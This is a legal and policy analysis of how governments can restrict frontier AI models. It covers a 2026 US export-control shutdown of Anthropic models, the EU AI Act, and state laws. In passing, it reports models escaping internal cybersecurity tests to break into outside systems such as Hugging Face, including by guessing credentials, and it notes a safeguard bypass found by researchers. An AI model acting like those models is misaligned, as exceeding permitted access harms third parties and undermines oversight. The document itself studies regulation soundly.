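At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's other customers had been able to keep using Claude during its court fight with the Pentagon, but the company responded to this order by switching both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

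### What the order required

Anthropic had released the two products on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous.

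The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it within a country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently wanted a full shutdown. According to a reporter's post collected by Backlist, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the company could no longer make the model available.

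### What the government knew

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

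Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a route to "unrestricted cybersecurity capabilities" such as finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. It later found that several weaker models could identify everything in Amazon's report, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If those results are right, Fable 5's marginal risk, the danger it added beyond what people could already do, was roughly zero for the tasks in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the tests.

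The tests show that the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but somebody else might have taken the same method further. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model underneath. So the dispute was about whether the safeguards kept the public from using the dangerous ability, not whether the ability existed.

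One narrow bypass is weak evidence that they didn't, because Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry has some. Suppose officials had put the chance that Fable 5's safeguards were badly broken at 10%. Suppose also that researchers would find a narrow bypass within days 90% of the time if the safeguards were broken, and 60% of the time if they were sound. After the discovery, the chance that they were broken would be

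(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%.

If sound safeguards would yield such a bypass only 10% of the time, the answer would be 50%. The case for the order therefore depended on how unlikely such a discovery would be if the safeguards were sound. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That makes it less likely that the safeguards were badly broken. Officials may have had a good reply to this evidence, but they did not include one in the letter.

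### The terms of return

Anthropic and Commerce then held talks. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a report carried by Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for assessing the security of AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

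Fable 5 came back after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

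Anthropic also promised to give officials more early access to future models and their safeguards, to lend staff and computing power to government testing, and to report serious bypasses quickly. It described these commitments as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals, so they may not have been a condition of the models' return. But a company has good reason to offer more than it thinks necessary when its best products are off the market and it doesn't know what would satisfy the regulator.

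Mythos 5 returned first, even though it has fewer safeguards. That makes sense if officials were content to control Mythos 5 by choosing its users, whereas Fable 5 was open to everyone and had to be safe whoever used it. The sequence also suggests the government could have started with a narrower order, because the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, which Mythos 5 had never depended on.

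### How far it was capability alone

The order was much closer to a restriction based on capability alone than the action against China Telecom was. Anthropic had no hostile foreign owner, and the government did not accuse it of breaking a promise. The company said nobody had told it of a bypass that led to harm. The Amazon finding was evidence of capability, since researchers had produced it deliberately in a test.

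The government acted because of new evidence about how easily the public could reach the underlying capability, not because of the capability alone. Officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch and did not stop it. They acted three days after the launch, when the new evidence led them to conclude that the safeguards had failed to contain the capability. The main remedy was therefore a better safeguard.

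The government might have had other motives, given its quarrel with Anthropic over military use. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, relays a report that Fable 5's return needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA). Both agencies have expertise in cyberattacks, so their involvement doesn't show bad faith, but it is a reason to want officials to write down why they acted.

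### How export law can reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system through regulations. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

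The bureau usually publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can also tell one company by private letter that a particular product now needs one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) notes that the bureau sent such letters to the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2025 about products bound for China. The letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds.

Section 4817 of the Act, as numbered in the U.S. Code, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Officials from several departments must first identify such a technology through a process in which they give public notice, take comments, and consider how controls would affect its development in the United States. Commerce may then control the technology, including on an interim basis "by informing a person that a license is required". Because the power applies to technology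 "identified pursuant to" that process, it is awkward to use on a model three days after its release.

The second ground was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will divert a product to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give this ground some factual basis. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use such a ground for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person, regardless of country.

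It is also doubtful that a user who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user gets only an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules.

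Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. But the Harvard essay compares a model's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the readable source code.

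Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible, though the facts were murky. He suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. That would fit working attack code better than most of Fable 5's output. However, the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

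### What a court could check

The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts Commerce's functions, with two exceptions, from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to consult the public on new rules, the rules for formal hearings and the whole chapter on judicial review. The exemption removes the question a judge would ordinarily ask, which is whether substantial evidence supported Commerce's finding of an unacceptable risk.

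That leaves a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) shows how hard that is to prove. FedEx had paid to settle charges that it carried aircraft parts and other goods to restricted recipients, then sued over the bureau's view that it could be liable without knowing of a violation. The judges required an "extreme" error, in which the agency crosses a clear line drawn by Congress, and wrote, quoting an earlier case, that "garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough".

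Eleven days later, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit again applied the test, this time to a dispute about facts. Commerce had barred exports to a spinning mill in Xinjiang because it concluded that the mill used forced labour, which the mill denied. Commerce's own regulation required "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company was acting against American interests, and the mill argued that Commerce had given no such facts. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the Pentagon ruling against Anthropic, refused to examine "the degree of support for its factual findings" because doing so would bring back the review that Congress had abolished.

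The regulation therefore set a standard of proof that an outsider could not enforce through this kind of claim. That standard resembles the "articulable basis" that Judge Lin demanded from the Pentagon, but she could check whether the Pentagon had one.

An Anthropic customer tried to challenge the June order. Legion LegalTech, a Canadian startup, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to restore its access before the shutdown destroyed its business, Mealey's' *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports. *Changji Esquel* weakens several arguments that would otherwise look good:

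- **The bureau's own guidance on remote access.** Katsas doubted that a breach of an agency's regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim, and advisory opinions have even less force than regulations.
- **A bill in Congress that would extend export controls to remote access.** Mayer Brown sees this as a sign that Commerce lacks the power now. Katsas rejected a similar argument from an unfinished bill.
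- **The missing notice and comment.** This is a better argument, because the duty is in the statute. Even if it succeeded, Commerce would still have its second ground.

Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from certain controls. Section 4817 says that Commerce "may not" use its emerging-technology power on anything that the sanctions law protects, although the Harvard essay describes this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. *Ultra vires* review exists to enforce specific prohibitions like this one, but a court would have to find that an AI model clearly counts as informational material, and that is not clear.

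*Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, may not help either, because it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose chapter on judicial review does not apply here. Moloney (2025) had already criticised the bureau's listings of foreign companies for lacking transparency and receiving little review in court.

The exemption does not mention the Constitution, so a developer could still claim that the government punished its speech or denied it a fair chance to respond, as Anthropic did successfully in California. Such a claim might force officials to produce evidence, but the court would be examining their motives or procedure, not setting a general standard for how dangerous a model must be. The case would also take months. The government lifted the controls when Legion's suit was a week old, so there was little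 left for a judge to stop.

Congress could demand reasons instead. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked Lutnick which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" his department had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all the same way. These are the right questions, but a letter from four members can't compel an answer or suspend an order.

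### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach in Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model reaches a classified threshold for cyber ability, and may give officials up to 30 days of access before release (Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA administers the classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The White House expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

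Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accuses the administration of then bypassing its own framework to use the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The disclaimer did not take away the licensing powers Commerce already held under export law. The framework was also unfinished. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop the benchmarking process. Fable 5 came out seven days into that period.

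A finished framework might not have prevented the dispute. A benchmark can measure a model's capabilities before release, but Amazon's report came after release and was about a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing those safeguards with the government. The government would still need some power to act after release, and the executive order offered only cooperation.

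### From an order to a request

The government kept some control over access after it lifted the June order. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks.

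*The Once and Future Fable 5* calls the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime" and claims that no company can offer a truly frontier model without the White House's permission. That goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI received a request, not an order. But refusing would have been risky, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. HSF Kramer likewise asks how voluntary the review can be after what happened to Anthropic. A developer that agrees to a request also has even less to challenge than one that receives a letter.

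The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework by 13 October, and describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A startup training a large model may therefore be unable to find out whether the rules apply to it.

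### Speed, secrecy and a test nobody can see

There is a good case for letting officials act within hours. If criminals can use a bypass to attack a hospital or a bank, a public consultation will end long after the damage is done. A letter to one company is quick to send and easy to withdraw, and this one lasted less than three weeks.

A short suspension is easier to justify than a ban only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. In the C/H formula, C is far smaller when a model is stopped for two weeks than for a year. But if the danger is the same afterwards, H also covers only two weeks' worth of harm, so the probability needed to justify the suspension hardly changes. In June, Anthropic built a new classifier and the government checked the safeguards, so the time was used. Whether that justified taking a product away from what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of people depends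 on how serious the bypass was.

There are also good reasons for secrecy. Officials should not publish a way past a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the flaw. If the NSA released its benchmark questions, developers could train their models on the answers, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks most worry the agency.

These reasons justify hiding the method for a few weeks and the questions for as long as the test is in use. They are much weaker reasons to hide the score that triggers a restriction, the developer's own result or the legal standard. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent tasks and the restriction covers any model that solves at least 50. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run would reach 50 by luck about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, that would happen only about 2.5% of the time. A developer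 who knew these figures could ask for a longer test. One who received only the verdict could not tell whether the model was dangerous or had reached the threshold by luck, and, like Zakharov, would have to argue without seeing the government's evidence.

The government can also share secret evidence with a few people without publishing it. The Pentagon had already given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, so officials could have shown the evidence to cleared staff on 12 June, or within days. Judges read classified material in China Telecom's case, but judicial review would be much less useful under export law, because the statute gives a judge no power to set the June order aside for weak evidence.

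Anthropic objected to how the government used its power to block models, not to the power itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the order. The company said the government should block unsafe models under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. That is probably true if officials applied the rule consistently, since every current model has such weaknesses. Without a published standard, however, officials can apply the rule to one company and not to others.

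## The EU AI Act's test for restricting a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model, or take it off the European market, because of what the model can do. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. The evidence it needs differs from one step to the next, and the Act's wording is vaguest for the harshest measures.

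### From computing power to "systemic risk"

The Act's strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, quotes the start of the definition, "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The harm must be large in scale, but it can be foreseeable rather than actual, so the rules can apply before an incident occurs. Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

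*Article 51* of the Act (European Commission online edition) puts every model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class. Despite its name, the class describes a hazard more than a risk, because the Commission does not have to estimate how likely or severe any harm would be.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying a model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about

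6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

operations, which is just over the line. With half as many parameters and the same data, it would need 6 × 10^24 and escape the presumption.

The computing power used to train a model does not measure what the model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. The presumption would no longer apply to it, even though it would be just as capable. The Commission must therefore update the threshold when necessary, and it can designate individual models that fall below it. Its criteria include test results, autonomy and commercial reach. The Act presumes commercial reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The Commission could therefore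 designate a model partly because many firms use it.

### Who has to show what

| Step | Who has to show what | Test in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by computing power | The developer, that its model poses no systemic risk | "sufficiently substantiated arguments" |
| Designation of a single model | The Commission, that the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the top class | A list of criteria |
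| Evaluation for systemic risk | The Commission, only its legal basis, purpose and reasons for wanting access | No minimum level of suspicion |
| Mitigation | The Commission, using its own evaluation | "serious and substantiated concern", and "necessary and appropriate" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission | "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | The Commission, that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | No stated standard of proof |

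A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the developer can argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Commission guidelines require it to base that argument on the model's capabilities, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose nobody can tell whether a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, that uncertainty counts against the developer and the model stays in the class. If it was trained with fewer, the Commission has to make the case for designating it.

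Putting the burden on the developer is reasonable at this step because the developer knows the model best and classification takes nothing off the market. According to the European Commission's guidance, a developer whose model is classified has to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A mistake can still take months to correct, because a developer whose model the Commission has designated individually must wait six months and find new reasons before it can ask for a reassessment.

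### Getting access to the model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the developer's documents and answers have proved insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model already classed as posing systemic risk, to investigate those risks. Under *Article 90*, the Act's scientific panel may prompt such an investigation by reporting a suspected concrete risk, but the office doesn't have to wait for the panel.

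To order chemical tests, the EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspicion. The second power requires less, because the AI Office can evaluate a model classified solely on computing power, as long as it gives reasons.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the European Commission access to source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. A developer that refuses access risks a fine for the refusal alone, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Staffing may limit how much the Commission can use these powers, since the evaluation unit had 36 people just before they began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

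### "Serious and substantiated concern"

*Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- **Point (a):** steps to comply with basic duties, such as documenting the model.
- **Point (b):** mitigation, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- **Point (c):** restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

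The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to mitigation, under point (b), and does not appear in point (c). The Act calls all these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

No court has interpreted the phrase "serious and substantiated concern". "Substantiated" requires evidence, which rules out the mere conjecture that EU judges rejected in the virginiamycin case. "Concern" suggests something weaker than a finding that the risk more likely than not exists. "Serious" could describe either how strong the grounds for concern are or how bad the harm would be.

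Suppose an evaluation leaves a 30% chance that a model could help criminals shut down a power grid. The Commission would not meet a "more likely than not" standard, but it could plausibly claim a serious and substantiated concern. If the chance were 1%, whether it could still claim this might depend on which meaning of "serious" the judges chose.

The standard is probably somewhat higher than the "articulable basis" that Judge Lin wanted from the Pentagon, because the concern has to come from an evaluation of the model. The evaluation provides evidence of capability, so the Commission can require mitigation before anything has gone wrong. An incident is not enough on its own. Even if a model had broken into a hospital's computers, the AI Office would have to evaluate it before demanding better safeguards under point (b).

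### A vaguer test for a recall

Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can make a developer add a safeguard, but not before it can make the developer withdraw the model. A sensible explanation is that the Commission may also need the withdrawal power, in point (c), against a developer that persistently refuses to document its model, even if nobody thinks the model dangerous. A condition about systemic risk would make it harder to use the power in such a case.

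If the Commission considers a model dangerous, a court should still require at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation. EU measures must be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why better safeguards were not enough, which would be hard to do without evidence of the danger. But the Act doesn't make this explicit, and the virginiamycin ruling suggests that judges would not require the Commission to work through every milder option. Developers can't be sure how much evidence a recall requires until a court decides.

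The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act. Failing to assess or reduce the danger from a model's ability would be a breach, but the ability alone would not.

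A developer might challenge this emergency power because an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it, and the two provisions this regulation relies on concern evaluations and proceedings for fines. The Commission could reasonably reply that in 1980 the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases, although the competition rules of the time did not mention such measures.

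### Fines, rights of defence and court review

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that period is suspended while its decision is before the EU courts, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

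Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the complete documents if they promise not to share them. This arrangement resembles what Justice Gorsuch wanted for classified evidence, and a similar one would have helped Anthropic in June. But the Commission can withhold some documents in exceptional circumstances, and it does not disclose its internal papers.

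These safeguards apply to proceedings for fines, but the Commission can request a recall before it opens such proceedings. The developer then has the more general rights under EU product law that Article 94 makes applicable. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases it can act before the developer responds.

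A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding measure. If the judges follow the titanium dioxide case, they will check whether the Commission considered all the relevant facts but will not redo the science. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a recall, so the developer would have to request a suspension separately. EU judges could still examine the evidence for a restriction, while American export law largely prevents courts from doing so.

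### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases under the Act may not settle what Article 93 means, because they began with incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

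The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

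Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could fine the companies for that failure without showing serious and substantiated concern about what either company's models might do next. The Commission may have an even simpler case on reporting. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, an online software library.

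The incidents are also good evidence of capability, since they show what the models can do to real systems. But a ruling based on them would not establish that the Commission can act on test results alone.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the regulatory news service MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before release.

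*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, a research model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. This finding helps OpenAI. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

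The Commission says developers of advanced models have to manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 52 gives this view some support, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before training has crossed the threshold. Andrš also argues that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

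The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The companies' argument is strong for a model meant only for use inside the laboratory, but weak for one already on sale. The exemption lets researchers experiment freely, and there is much less reason for it once an experiment has reached someone else's server. Even so, judges may hesitate to approve a large fine based on the law's purpose when its wording favours the developer.

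Even if the Act applies, a recall would do little about a model that was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a developer could say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the developer had fixed the problem. That restriction would probably be a mitigation measure under Article 93, so the Commission would need an evaluation and a serious and substantiated concern.

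### California and New York

California's SB 53 lets officials demand information about powerful models but not stop a release. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that retraining counts towards the computing total but the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. A developer that disclosed a serious danger and followed its own plan could still release the model.

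New York came closer to a ban with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, and judges would have had to decide how much capability evidence was enough. Governor Hochul and the legislature then agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the law closer to California's, so no official will be able to use the Act to block a model because of what it can do. From January 2027, large developers will instead have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

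## What the cases share, and which standard would suit AI models

New York's lawmakers took the ban out of the RAISE Act before any judge had to decide how much evidence would justify using it. Judges in cases from other fields have given quite different answers to that question. The rows below are ordered roughly from the mildest measure to the most severe.

| Case | What somebody had to show | Capability evidence | Incidents or harm | Measure | Alternatives considered | Outcome |
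|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clapper* (2013) | Interception "certainly impending" | Power and equipment to intercept calls | None proved under the new law | None; citizens wanted a hearing | Not at issue | No hearing, 5–4 |
| *Zakharov* (2015) | A law that covers everyone, and no effective remedy | Direct access to phone networks | None proved against him | None; a citizen wanted a hearing | Not at issue | Russia lost |
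| EHA (1988) | More than a theoretical basis for suspicion | Harm to animal fetuses at high doses | None in people | Tests at the makers' expense | Not required | EPA won |
| Titanium dioxide (2025) | Reliable evidence of a hazard | Tumours in one rat experiment | None in people | Cancer warning | A higher category, rejected | Annulled |
| Benzene (1980) | Significant risk, more likely than not | Estimates for low doses missing | Leukaemia, mostly at higher exposures | Tighter workplace limit | Lowest feasible limit only | Struck down, 5–4 |
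| Leaded petrol (1976) | That emissions "will endanger" health | Exhaust lead raises blood lead | No illness traced to exhausts | Five-year reduction | Gradual cut instead of a ban | Upheld, 5–4 |
| Pentagon, section 3252 (2026) | Possible sabotage by "an adversary" | Anthropic trains each version | Refusals at the CDC | Exclusion from military systems | No analysis | Struck down |
| Pentagon, section 4713 (2026) | Possible manipulation by "any person" | Refusals trained into Claude | Refusals at the CDC | Exclusion from military systems | Secretary's finding accepted | Upheld, 2–1 |
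| Virginiamycin (2002) | Some probability of harm, beyond conjecture | Resistance might spread to people | None proved in people | Ban from animal feed | Four other antibiotics remained | Upheld |
| TikTok (2025) | That China "might" take the data | Data collection and Chinese legal power | Staff in China could open US data | Sale or ban | Separate US subsidiary, rejected | Upheld, 9–0 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | "Unacceptable risk", with little court review | A way past Fable 5's safeguards | None disclosed | Worldwide shutdown for 18 days | None published | Lifted, no ruling |
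| China Telecom (2022) | Public interest, more likely than not | Could copy and misroute traffic | Misrouted traffic and broken promises | Loss of licence | Stricter terms, rejected | Upheld unanimously |
| Asbestos (1991) | Unreasonable risk and the "least burdensome" rule | Well established | Cancer and lung disease | Almost complete ban | Only a ban compared with existing rules | Mostly struck down |

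Thirteen cases can't establish a general rule, but they can show where a supposed rule fails.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

More severe measures did not always need stronger proof, and governments lost less often towards the bottom of the table than such a rule would predict. China Telecom lost its licence because of a prediction, and the EU banned virginiamycin without a proven link to human illness, while judges annulled a warning about titanium dioxide. The rule holds better when one legislature has set the proof for two measures. Congress required less proof of danger for the EPA to order tests of a chemical than to restrict one, and the EPA won its case on testing EHA but lost most of its asbestos ban. A legislature that wants a ban to need more proof than a test therefore has to write that into the law. The EU's AI Act does not do this, since its clearest evidence requirement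 applies to mitigation and is missing from the clause on recalls.

Proof of capability alone was rarely enough. Regulators usually also pointed to who would use the product or be exposed to it, citing facts such as Beijing's control over ByteDance or the lead in city air. In June 2026 they pointed to the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. But the EU can classify a chemical as a carcinogen, or an AI model as a systemic risk, without estimating exposure, and an American court let the EPA ban asbestos products that nobody was making. None of these measures took away anything people were buying, which may be why capability alone was enough.

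Deference on national security helped the government against China Telecom, against TikTok and, in the D.C. Circuit, against Anthropic. Judge Lin, the exception, would not let deference make up for a gap in the evidence. Judges also gave officials wide latitude on lead and virginiamycin, where security was not at stake. In most of these cases officials had made a forecast that no judge could check. No experiment can reveal Beijing's intentions, for example. But much of the evidence about AI comes from tests that a second laboratory can repeat, as Anthropic did when it gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Courts have less reason to defer to officials about such results.

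Statutory wording decided some of the cases. Anthropic won against the Pentagon under a statute that refers to "an adversary" and lost under one that refers to "any person". In other cases, judges disagreed about what the statute meant. The D.C. Circuit split over the meaning of "manipulate", and the justices in the benzene case split over whether the Act at issue required a significant risk at all. AI laws also leave much for judges to interpret. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how anyone could verify compliance.

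### Two meanings of "capability"

Part of the difficulty is that "capability" covers two different things. China Telecom could misuse its position because other people's traffic passed through its network, whereas benzene can cause harm whoever owns the factory.

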